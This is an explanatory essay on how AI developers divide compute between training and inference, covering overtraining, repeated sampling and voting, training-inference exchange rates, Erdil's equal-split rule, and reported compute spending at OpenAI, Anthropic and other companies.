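The developer has to choose a size before anyone has used the model. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* criticises Sardana and colleagues' method for needing an estimate of how many tokens the model will ever process. That estimate can be badly wrong. According to Epoch AI, demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded what providers had expected. Until then, developers had chosen model sizes to keep training costs low.

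A wrong guess about demand wastes relatively little compute, because total compute changes slowly around the optimal model size. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects demand of one trillion tokens. The best size is then 20 billion parameters, according to the refitted constants. If demand turns out to be ten trillion tokens, the developer uses 27% more compute than with the ideal 11.6-billion-parameter model. Planning for ten trillion and getting one trillion uses 28% more than the ideal. Ignoring inference and then getting ten trillion uses 75% more, so a guess within a factor of ten is much better than no guess.

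Demand also depends on the model's size, but the calculation treats demand as fixed. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller model of the same quality may attract more use because it responds faster. It is also cheaper to run. If halving the cost of a token doubles the number of tokens people want, the provider's inference bill stays the same, but its users get twice as much use from the model. A method that minimises cost for a fixed demand doesn't count this benefit, so it probably recommends models that are somewhat too large.

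Two other considerations favor training a larger model. Overtraining needs more text, which is already scarce at the largest budgets, so shrinking a model like Nesov's for 2028 would require repeating the text many more times. A developer can also train a large model and then compress it, for example by training a smaller one to imitate it. The calculation doesn't cover this case because it assumes that developers use a model at the size they trained it.

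### Using a small model many times

So far, every request has used the model once. For some tasks, a developer can instead generate many answers and keep a correct one, and a smaller model can generate more answers with the same compute. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in 27 attempts, compared with 50% for a single attempt by a model that succeeds half the time.

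Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into the choice of model size. They count $2Nk$ FLOP for inference, which is one forward pass for each of the $k$ samples, and look for the best result with

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}} \quad\text{and}\quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

Their first method extends the Chinchilla formula with a term for the number of samples:

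$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here $L$ is the average of $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ over the questions in a task. With both budgets used up, a smaller $N$ allows more training text and more samples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{\gamma G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The last term is positive, so the best model is always smaller than the compute-optimal one. Experiments are needed only to find how much smaller.

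The second method predicts pass@k itself, which requires knowing how difficulty varies between questions. Suppose a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Applying the pass@k formula to its average success rate of 50% gives 99.9% for ten attempts, but the true pass@10 is 50%. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by fitting a distribution of success rates for each model.

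They fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks, including science questions, predicting the last word of a passage, and one-step or two-step arithmetic. Both methods gave much smaller and more heavily trained models than the Chinchilla rule does, and the second method differed from the rule more than the first.

#### Tests of the prediction

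Roberts and colleagues then refitted their formulas using only the 85 models with ordinary ratios and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The first method was off by 2.8% on average and the second by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues found the same bias when they fitted only models with ordinary ratios.

For a direct comparison, they gave all models a training budget of $2.56 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and an inference budget of $2 \times 10^9$. That inference budget is enough for 27 samples from a 37-million-parameter model, but only one from a 901-million-parameter model. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three that had training data. The table shows some of the pass@k results, with model sizes in brackets.

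| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model by the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy, after fine-tuning on answers | 8.2% (37 million) | 3.4% (455 million) |
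| Science exam questions (SciQ), after fine-tuning on answers | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |

The $6ND$ rule gives about 3,100 training tokens per parameter for the 37-million-parameter models. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, as expected if overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but the recommended number of tokens per parameter stayed far above the Chinchilla ratio.

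The direction of these results is convincing for small models, but the size of the gap is less so. On five of the eight tasks before fine-tuning, the model in the last column had 901 million parameters, which at this budget means only about 5 tokens per parameter. It was undertrained even by the Chinchilla rule, and a model with 20 tokens per parameter would have got about twice as many samples. Some of the scores are also so low that neither model is useful. Finally, Roberts and colleagues calculated the success rates from the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, rather than by drawing answers and checking them.

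The forecasts for large models are much more speculative because they extend to $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments.

#### What the two budgets leave open

Roberts and colleagues fix $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{inf}}$ separately in their equations, although they describe the problem as dividing a total compute budget. The inference budget is per token served, so it has to be multiplied by the total number of tokens served before it can be compared with the training budget. Their method finds the best model for two chosen budgets, but it can't be used to determine whether moving compute from one to the other would help.

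Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer among the $k$ samples. A programmer can often run tests on code, and software can check a formal proof. Essays and medical questions usually have no such test, so extra samples help much less.

### When nothing can check the answers

Without a checker, a common approach is to choose an answer by voting among the samples. Wu, Sun and colleagues studied this in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) for school and competition mathematics, using models that other groups had trained. In most of their tests, a second model scored each solution, and the votes were weighted by these scores.

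Accuracy under voting provably approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows. With simple majority voting, the limit is the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With ten samples, the chance that at least one is right (pass@10) is 97%, but adding more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Weighting the votes by a good scoring model raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

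Small models therefore do best at low inference budgets, and larger ones overtake them once the small ones stop improving. For Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, Wu and colleagues fitted the best size for a given inference budget $C$ per question:

$$\log_{10} C = 1.19\,\log_{10} N + 2.03$$

Wu and colleagues highlight budgets from $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, a 64-fold range. Over that range, the best model size rises from about 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, while the number of tokens generated per question only doubles, from about 2,400 to 4,600. Almost all of the extra compute should therefore go into a larger model instead of more samples. This is nearly the opposite of what one would do with a perfect checker, although they also left out training compute, which counts against the larger models.

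They nevertheless emphasise the advantage of small models, because real budgets usually run out before those models stop improving. On competition problems, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, beat its 34-billion-parameter version until it had drawn 128 samples, and needed about half the compute to reach the same accuracy. With a search method that drops weak solutions partway through, the smaller model solved 46.8% of the problems using 32 samples, compared with 45.5% using 256 ordinary samples, and used about a seventh of the compute.

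These compute figures appear to leave out the scoring model, which had 34 billion parameters in every experiment. The published totals match the compute needed to generate the solutions alone. If the scoring model processes every token, it adds $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token, which raises the compute for the 7-billion-parameter model almost sixfold but only doubles it for the larger one. The small model would then need roughly 50% more compute than the large one for the same accuracy, instead of half as much. The difference in time or money would be smaller, because processing existing tokens is faster than generating new ones. But a developer who plans to save compute with a small model and many samples has to include the compute used to pick the answer.

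## How to divide total compute between training and inference

With a fixed total budget, a developer can train a strong model that answers briefly, or train a weaker one and spend more compute on each answer through longer reasoning or more attempts. If both plans give equally good answers, the better one uses less compute over the model's life. Comparing them requires an exchange rate, which is how much inference compute a given amount of extra training saves. Most estimates of this rate are within a factor of two or three of one to one. At such rates, the plan that uses the least compute spends roughly similar amounts on training and inference.

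### Techniques for trading one against the other

Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques in 2023 and estimated how far four of them can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. They counted only the range in which saving 1% of one kind of compute takes less than 6% more of the other. The table gives these ranges in orders of magnitude, so 0.7 means a factor of 5.

| Technique | Measured on | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
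|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | Image models | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tree search | The board game Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, unlimited attempts | Programming problems | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, ten attempts submitted | Programming problems | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | | no estimate | no estimate |

The overtraining range agrees well with the refitted Chinchilla constants. Under these constants, a model reaches the 6-to-1 limit at about 21% of the compute-optimal size, where it needs ten times the training compute and reduces inference compute by a factor of 4.7. Villalobos and Atkinson also give an example in which a hundredfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten. That would require a model at 10% of the compute-optimal size, but under the refitted constants no model below about 15% can reach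 the same loss.

Pruning means deleting the weights closest to zero after training. In the analysed version, the developer deletes 20% of the weights, resets the rest to their starting values, trains again and repeats. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights and take only 4.5 times the compute of a single training run, because each round trains a smaller model than the last. The largest models tolerated the most pruning, possibly because they were overfitting. Combining pruning with overtraining probably brings little extra benefit, because both reduce inference compute by making the model smaller.

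The evidence on tree search comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex by having them play against themselves. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines determines the inference compute. Jones varied this number from 1 to 512 on a 9×9 board. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. He had expected inference to need much less compute than training. On reflection, he thought search could substitute for training because it has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

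Villalobos and Atkinson extended these experiments and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the player's skill. For weak players, one order of magnitude more training compute saved 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute. For strong players, saving 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute took 1.6 more of training compute. At perfect play, extra training could no longer replace inference compute, because even a larger network can't play perfectly without search.

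The millionfold range in inference compute for repeated sampling is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, and relies on a curve extended to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping. They also stop helping when the developer can submit only a few of the answers, because the filter that picks them is imperfect.

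The effects of techniques that work in different ways can add up. In Hex, the combined range of overtraining and tree search was close to the sum of their separate ranges. Villalobos and Atkinson still expected combinations to save at most two or three factors of ten on tasks without an easy way to check answers.

### Newer measurements on longer thinking

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a language model that got extra inference compute with one about 14 times larger that answered once. Both faced the same competition mathematics problems, and both plans used the same total FLOP. Suppose the larger model has $M$ times the parameters and the same training text, and users' tokens number $R$ times the training tokens. The small model can then use

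$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its usual inference compute. For $M = 14$, that is 258 times at $R = 0.16$, 63 times at $R = 0.79$ and 16 times at $R = 22$. The allowance shrinks with use because the small model's saving on training has to stretch over more questions.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when use was light, while the larger model generally did better on the hardest questions or with heavy use. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the larger one got no additional training text and Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty (2,048 samples per question).

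Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this improved early models' scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more pretraining would have. Much of that gain came from longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

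Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025) tries to separate the two effects using OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain. For pretraining, Ord treats 100 times more compute as equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. This is a generous reading of Jones, whose figure of 15 times more inference for every 10 times more training gives only 225 (15 × 15).

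Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the figure for reinforcement learning is based on a few points from charts with unnumbered horizontal axes. It also cites experiments, at much smaller budgets, in which a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. That could bring the rate close to one to one.

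### The argument for equal spending

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues for spending similar amounts on training and inference, after noticing that OpenAI seemed to spend about the same on each. He assumes that a developer wants to give a known number of users answers of a certain quality with as little compute as possible, and can move compute freely between training and inference. He also assumes that increasing training compute by $b$ factors of ten reduces the inference compute needed for the same quality by $a$ factors of ten.

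Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Increasing training compute tenfold reduces inference compute to a tenth, so the developer now uses 10 units for each. Users get the same answers, and the total falls from 101 units to 20.

For other rates, let $T$ and $I$ be the training and inference compute of the cheapest plan. Any other plan of equal quality uses $T \cdot 10^{bt}$ and $I \cdot 10^{-at}$ for some number $t$, so its total is

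$$S(t) = T \cdot 10^{bt} + I \cdot 10^{-at}$$

The cheapest plan is the one at $t = 0$, so the slope there must be zero:

$$S'(0) = \ln 10\,(bT - aI) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{I}{T} = \frac{b}{a},\qquad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is a minimum and not a maximum, because both terms of $S$ curve upwards.

Erdil's second example has $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and a budget of 300 units. The rule gives 200 to training and 100 to inference. Starting from an equal split of 150 and 150, a developer who increases training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude can reduce inference compute by 0.2 orders of magnitude, which lowers the total to about 283. Starting from 200 and 100, the same step raises the total to about 315, and the reverse step raises it to about 317.

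The saving of 17 units is small, and no plan of that quality uses noticeably less than 283 units. An equal split is therefore a fairly safe default, and the table shows that this also holds for other rates.

| $a:b$ | Best share for training | Extra compute with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2:1 | 67% | 6% |
| 3:1 | 75% | 14% |
| 5:1 | 83% | 27% |
| 10:1 | 91% | 47% |

Inverting the exchange rate between training and inference compute swaps their shares and leaves the extra compute unchanged. Over the ranges Villalobos and Atkinson give, the average rate runs from 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute for 1.2 of training compute (overtraining) to 6 for 3 (unlimited sampling), so the best share for training is between 37% and 67%.

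The rule also works for more than two uses of compute, because the same condition applies to each pair. With Ord's rates, pretraining should get 1.5 times as much compute as inference, and reinforcement learning half as much as inference. The shares are then 50% for pretraining, 17% for reinforcement learning and 33% for inference. These shares are illustrative, because reinforcement learning works partly by making longer answers worthwhile, which increases inference compute.

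#### Overtraining as a special case

The same rule gives the condition for the overtrained model that uses the least total compute, which is that inference compute divided by training compute equals $\rho - 1$. To make the model 1% smaller at the same loss, the developer needs $\rho$% more text. Training compute is proportional to size times text, so it rises by $(\rho - 1)$%, while inference compute falls by 1%. Hence $b/a = \rho - 1$. In Sardana and colleagues' worked case, $\rho$ was 1.75, so training gets $1/1.75$, or 57%, of the compute.

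In this case the rate varies with model size. It is zero at the compute-optimal size, where a small saving in inference takes almost no extra training compute, and it exceeds 7 to 1 when the model is a fifth of that size. Erdil correctly notes that his result needs only the local rate, which holds for small changes around the developer's actual plan. But the local rate depends on demand, which weakens the argument that the rule leads to equal spending.

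For the overtrained models that minimize total compute, the ratio of inference to training compute rises from 0.24 to 7.3 as demand grows from 1 to 1,500 times the compute-optimal amount of training text. If models stayed at the compute-optimal size, the ratio would rise from about 0.33 to 500. At high demand, overtraining alone therefore brings training and inference compute much closer together, but it doesn't make them equal.

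### Testing the premises

Erdil thinks his conclusion would most likely fail because developers can trade extra training compute for lower inference compute only up to a limit. A developer might use every known technique for this and still use far more compute on inference than on training. Suppose training takes 1 unit of compute and inference takes 10,000, and the techniques can cut inference by at most a factor of ten, with training compute rising by the same factor. The best plan is then to use 10 units for training and 1,000 for inference, which still puts about 99% of the compute into inference.

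He answers that the measured rates are far from the 10 to 1 that such an imbalance would require. But Villalobos and Atkinson excluded rates beyond 6 to 1 when they defined their ranges, so their table couldn't have contained a rate of 10 to 1. Some developers are already close to the limit. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and overtraining it further to save 1% of inference compute would take about 4% more training compute.

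New techniques can extend the range, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, is already common. The range has also grown in the other direction. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), also by Ord, points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. Part of that gain came from o3's better training, though, so it isn't purely an exchange of training compute for inference compute.

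Some tasks may have no useful exchange rate between training and inference compute. Snell and colleagues saw very little benefit from extra inference on their hardest questions. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where extra samples beat extra training only if the task is easy enough and answers are scored well. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds, in another simplified model, that training can make each attempt at inference more useful. While it does, the best split gives training more compute than a fixed exchange rate would suggest.

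#### Quality and use don't stay fixed

The rule holds quality and use constant, although a better or cheaper model attracts more use. It still gives the cheapest plan if the developer uses the demand expected after the change in quality or price, because using more compute than necessary to provide any given quality and volume wastes money. Speed is an exception because users may prefer a quick answer to an equally good slow one, which favours allocating more compute to training than the rule gives.

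Rising inference bills are also weak evidence that developers are substituting inference for training. Greenblatt notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that models now complete larger tasks, which take more compute even if the model uses no more compute on each step.

#### Demand is uncertain

Erdil assumes that the developer knows how much people will use the model, but real developers have to guess. If use is lower than expected, the extra training compute can't be recovered, while the unused inference compute can go to something else. This is a reason to train somewhat less when demand is very uncertain.

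However, a wrong guess about demand wastes only a moderate amount of compute. In the overtraining example with 30 billion parameters, a tenfold error in estimating demand added less than 30% to the compute used. The developer can also adjust how long the model reasons after release.

#### Later compute is cheaper

Developers pay for training up front and for inference over the following months, when compute costs less. As with overtraining, the rule also holds for money, so inference spending divided by training spending should equal $b/a$. When inference is cheaper, the same share of spending buys more inference FLOP.

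Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a model from April 2025 took 43 million tokens to reach 27%, while one from December 2025 took 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If the price of inference fell that fast during a year of steady use, the average price would be 40 to 50% of the first day's price. With $a = b$, the developer should then plan for 2 to 2.5 times as much inference compute as training compute. This ratio is probably too high, because much of the decline comes from newer models. Replacing the old model with a newer one reduces the old model's lifetime demand, which makes a long training run less worthwhile.

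#### One training run serves everyone

More users make it worth training a better model that needs less inference per answer. The most intuitive objection overlooks this. It holds that training takes the same compute for a thousand users as for a billion, so a popular model's inference compute must eventually far exceed its training compute. That would be true if the developer kept the same model.

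*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers a total compute budget of $T + nc$, where $T$ is the training compute, $n$ is the number of questions and $c$ is the inference compute per question. If accuracy depends on a product of powers $T^x c^y$, the best share for training is $x/(x+y)$, regardless of the number of questions. When $x = y$, answering a hundred times as many questions at the same accuracy takes ten times the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per question, so total training and total inference compute both rise tenfold and remain equal.

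This reply assumes that training will remain a good way to reduce inference. Ord doubts this because pretraining has slowed and reinforcement learning is becoming expensive. Inference costs grow with every user, so a company can't spread them over more customers. Even if many people pay about \$1 a day for AI, few would pay \$1,000 a day for a model that uses 1,000 times the inference. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* expects the balance to stay roughly even. Reasoning models make inference for customers more valuable, but developers can also train new models on the output of reasoning models, and the compute used to generate that output counts as training. The essay notes that data on this are very limited.

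*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that developers use most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Any part of this that has to grow with the final run counts as training compute and belongs in $T$. Research that uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the final run doesn't affect the best split.

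### Increasing returns from running many copies

In the example with a hundred times more questions, total compute rose only tenfold. Epoch AI argues more generally that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas every human worker needs separate training.

The argument has two premises. Doubling the inference compute of a given model doubles its output, because twice as many copies do twice the work. And one factor of ten more training saves $c$ factors of ten of inference at equal output, so $c = a/b$. Together they imply that

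$$\text{output} \propto I \cdot T^{c}$$

If both $T$ and $I$ double, output rises by a factor of $2^{1+c}$. That factor is 4 with $c = 1$, and would be 4.5 with Jones's rate for Hex and 3 with the average rate for overtraining. For a fixed total, output is again highest when training's share of compute is $c/(1+c)$, or $a/(a+b)$.

This works even if the exchange holds only over a narrow range. Suppose a company has one unit each of training and inference compute, and $c = 1$. Running twice as many copies raises inference compute to 2 units and doubles the output. An even exchange then gives the same output with 2 units of training and 1 of inference. Doubling the copies again brings the company to 2 units of each, with four times the original output. The ratio of training to inference compute stayed between one half and two throughout, so the company can repeat the cycle.

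Doubling the compute can't more than double the output forever. More training eventually stops improving performance on any particular task, and each unit of output takes some minimum amount of compute. Selling more output may also lower its price. Twice as many copies do twice the useful work only if the work divides neatly among them. We can therefore expect increasing returns only for some number of doublings, and the effect weakens as $c$ falls. If more training no longer saved any inference, $c$ would be zero and doubling the compute would only double the output.

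Epoch AI applies the formula to an imaginary economy that uses AI to make more chips and uses them all to train and run AI. Each doubling of the chips eventually doubles the training compute, so growth keeps speeding up. The model leaves out chip wear and shortages of anything else, so it illustrates the mechanism but isn't a forecast.

### Choosing a split

The developer first estimates demand. In an example from Villalobos and Atkinson, 300 million users each ask one question a day and use 1,000 tokens per question, which adds up to 110 trillion tokens a year. A compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size needs 3.5 trillion training tokens, each of which takes three times as much compute as an inference token. Training would therefore take only a tenth as much compute as a year of inference. This imbalance suggests that the developer should train a smaller model for longer.

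The next step is to find the local exchange rate. For overtraining, the loss formula gives a rate of $\rho - 1$. For longer reasoning or repeated sampling, the developer can train two models with slightly different budgets and measure how much more inference the weaker one needs to match the stronger on real tasks. For example, if a model with half the training compute needs 2.5 times the inference, then $a/b = \log 2.5 / \log 2 = 1.3$, and training should get 57% of total compute. When several techniques are available, the developer should use the rate for the one that needs the least compute.

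The last steps are to solve for the split and recompute the model size. The new size changes the compute per token and often the exchange rate, so these steps usually take a few rounds. Each row below fixes a training share for the developer with $10^{24}$ FLOP in total and a demand of 3.9 trillion tokens. The inference budget then determines the model size, the training budget determines the amount of training text, and the refitted Chinchilla constants give the exchange rate, assuming 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal.

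| Share for training | Parameters | Training tokens | Inference ÷ training | Exchange rate, $b/a$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.00 | 0.00 | Train more |
| 60% | 51 billion | 1.9 trillion | 0.67 | 0.25 | Train more |
| 67% | 43 billion | 2.6 trillion | 0.50 | 0.48 | Stop |
| 75% | 32 billion | 3.9 trillion | 0.33 | 0.90 | Train less |

The best plan is to put about two thirds of the compute into training a 43-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. This model should match a compute-optimal model trained with about 20% more compute than the 64-billion-parameter one, while serving the same demand within the same total compute. If inference costs more per FLOP than training, the developer should multiply the inference column by that price ratio before comparing it with the exchange rate. For a model that will draw many samples per question,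 the formula of Roberts and colleagues can replace the ordinary loss formula, though they tested it only on models below a billion parameters. The developer should also check that there is enough text and memory for the new model size, since 2.6 trillion tokens are easy to find but a budget a thousand times larger would need far more.

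## What AI companies spend on training and inference

Erdil's rule predicts that a company will use about as much compute on training as on inference if the exchange rate between them is close to one to one. Reported figures for OpenAI in 2025 seem to match, since about half of its compute went to research and development (R&D) and half to serving users. But the training runs for its released models probably used only about a tenth of the R&D half, so inference used about ten times as much compute as those runs.

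The final training run produces a released model and spans pretraining through reinforcement learning. R&D compute includes that run as well as experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and models the company never releases. In company accounts, inference compute means the compute used to serve users. When a company reports what it spent on "training", it usually means all of its R&D compute, while $6ND$ covers only the pretraining part of the final run.

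### The reported figures

OpenAI reportedly spent \$6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and \$16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Denain and Wu put its R&D compute in 2024 at around \$5 billion, which leaves about \$1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an even split between R&D and inference in 2025, which implies about \$8 billion for each. OpenAI has committed to about \$50 billion of compute for 2026.

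Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at \$4.1 billion for R&D compute and \$2.7 billion for inference, both based on reporting by The Information. The first figure is what Anthropic reportedly spent on training models. Epoch AI calculated the second from expected revenue of \$4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue, or \$2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers. It treats all of that cost as compute.

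Anthropic has since published a prospectus, the document a company must release before it sells shares to the public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the prospectus puts compute and infrastructure for 2025 at \$7.33 billion, 8% more than the two earlier figures combined. R&D took 56% of the total if none of the difference was R&D, and 63% if all of it was.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus doesn't divide its compute spending between training and serving, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives limits from the prospectus's other figures. Anthropic spent \$8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most \$2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most \$640 million to free access to Claude, so at least \$5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation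 gives at least 51% for the first half of 2025.

Anthropic spent \$9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half, according to Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a \$63bn chip deal*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending, which was \$433 million in 2023, is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

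### Near-equality depends on the definition

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in January 2026. The table applies these percentages to the reported spending, and uses an assumed 10% for OpenAI in 2025 and for Anthropic.

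| Company and period | Inference | All R&D compute | Final runs | Inference ÷ R&D | Inference ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | \$1.8 billion | \$5 billion | \$480 million | 0.36 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | \$8.2 billion | \$8.2 billion | \$820 million (assumed) | 1.0 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | \$2.7 billion | \$4.1 billion | \$410 million (assumed) | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | \$3.0 billion | \$5.9 billion | \$590 million (assumed) | 0.51 | 5.1 |
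| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | \$38 million | \$142 million | \$32 million | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | \$9 million | \$183 million | \$23 million | 0.05 | 0.4 |

OpenAI's spending on training and inference in 2025 is nearly equal if training means all R&D. MiniMax's is nearly equal if training means final runs, but neither definition makes the two equal at every company.

The final-run figures are rough. Denain and Wu estimated them from the FLOP each released model probably took, and matched them to R&D spending over slightly different periods from those in the table. Their 90% interval for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 runs from \$5 million to \$51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 12%.

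Erdil's rule counts only the R&D compute that has to grow with the final run, which is an amount between the two definitions. If that was half of Anthropic's R&D compute in early 2026, the company's split between training and inference was almost exactly even. Nobody outside the company knows the actual share. As the share rises from a tenth to all of R&D compute, the ratio of inference to training falls from 5 to 0.5, which is too wide a range to test the rule.

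#### Spending in the same year

A company trains a model before anyone uses it, so R&D and inference spending in the same period mostly go to different models. This delay affects the comparison when spending grows quickly. Anthropic's inference spending, including free access, rose from about \$1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to \$3.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Its ratio of inference to R&D spending in early 2026 was 0.5, but if inference keeps growing at that rate, the ratio is about 0.8 when the same R&D is compared with inference six months later. OpenAI spent 1.6 times as much on inference in 2025 as on R&D in 2024.

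The rule also assumes that a company serves all its demand as cheaply as possible, but Anthropic says it doesn't have enough compute to meet demand. It manages its chips as a single pool and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US\$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. Using more chips for research therefore leaves fewer for customers, whose demand is already unmet. A low inference share may reflect the high value Anthropic places on research rather than low demand.

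This shortage may get worse. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, they expect this gap to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

Anthropic also has to order most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it owes many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, chief executive Dario Amodei has said that misjudging the growth rate by a year could bankrupt the company. If serving customers takes fewer chips than expected, the company can use the rest for research. The split in any half-year therefore depends partly on how well it predicted demand more than a year before.

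Still, if an equal split were best, Anthropic would use only about 6% more compute than necessary by putting two thirds into training.

### Inference in the training budget

"Inference" can mean either computation in which a model only makes forward passes or computation used to serve users. Companies use the second meaning in their accounts, and much of the compute they count as training is inference in the first sense.

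Reinforcement learning is the main example. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing takes $2N$ FLOP per token and updating takes $6N$, so writing uses a quarter of the compute if scoring takes almost none. Writing takes a larger share of the time because chips run further below their peak speed during that step. If they reach 5% of peak speed when writing and 25% when updating, the two steps take time in proportion to $2/0.05 = 40$ and $6/0.25 = 24$, so writing takes 62.5% of the time.

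Synthetic data raises the same problem. When a developer trains on rewritten text, the rewriting takes 40% of the operations, and all of them count as R&D.

If a quarter of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025 paid for generating text of these kinds, sorting the spending by type of computation instead of purpose would change its even split to about \$10 billion for inference and \$6 billion for training. Sorting by purpose is correct for Erdil's rule. A developer generates the training text once, however many people use the finished model, so generating it is a cost of improving the model.

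Staff use of AI is harder to classify, because the same coding agent might help build the next model, which is R&D, and then work on a billing system, which is not. Anthropic's R&D figure includes its own use of Claude, for example to write code. Staff use may be growing quickly across the industry, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

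#### Models that cloud companies run

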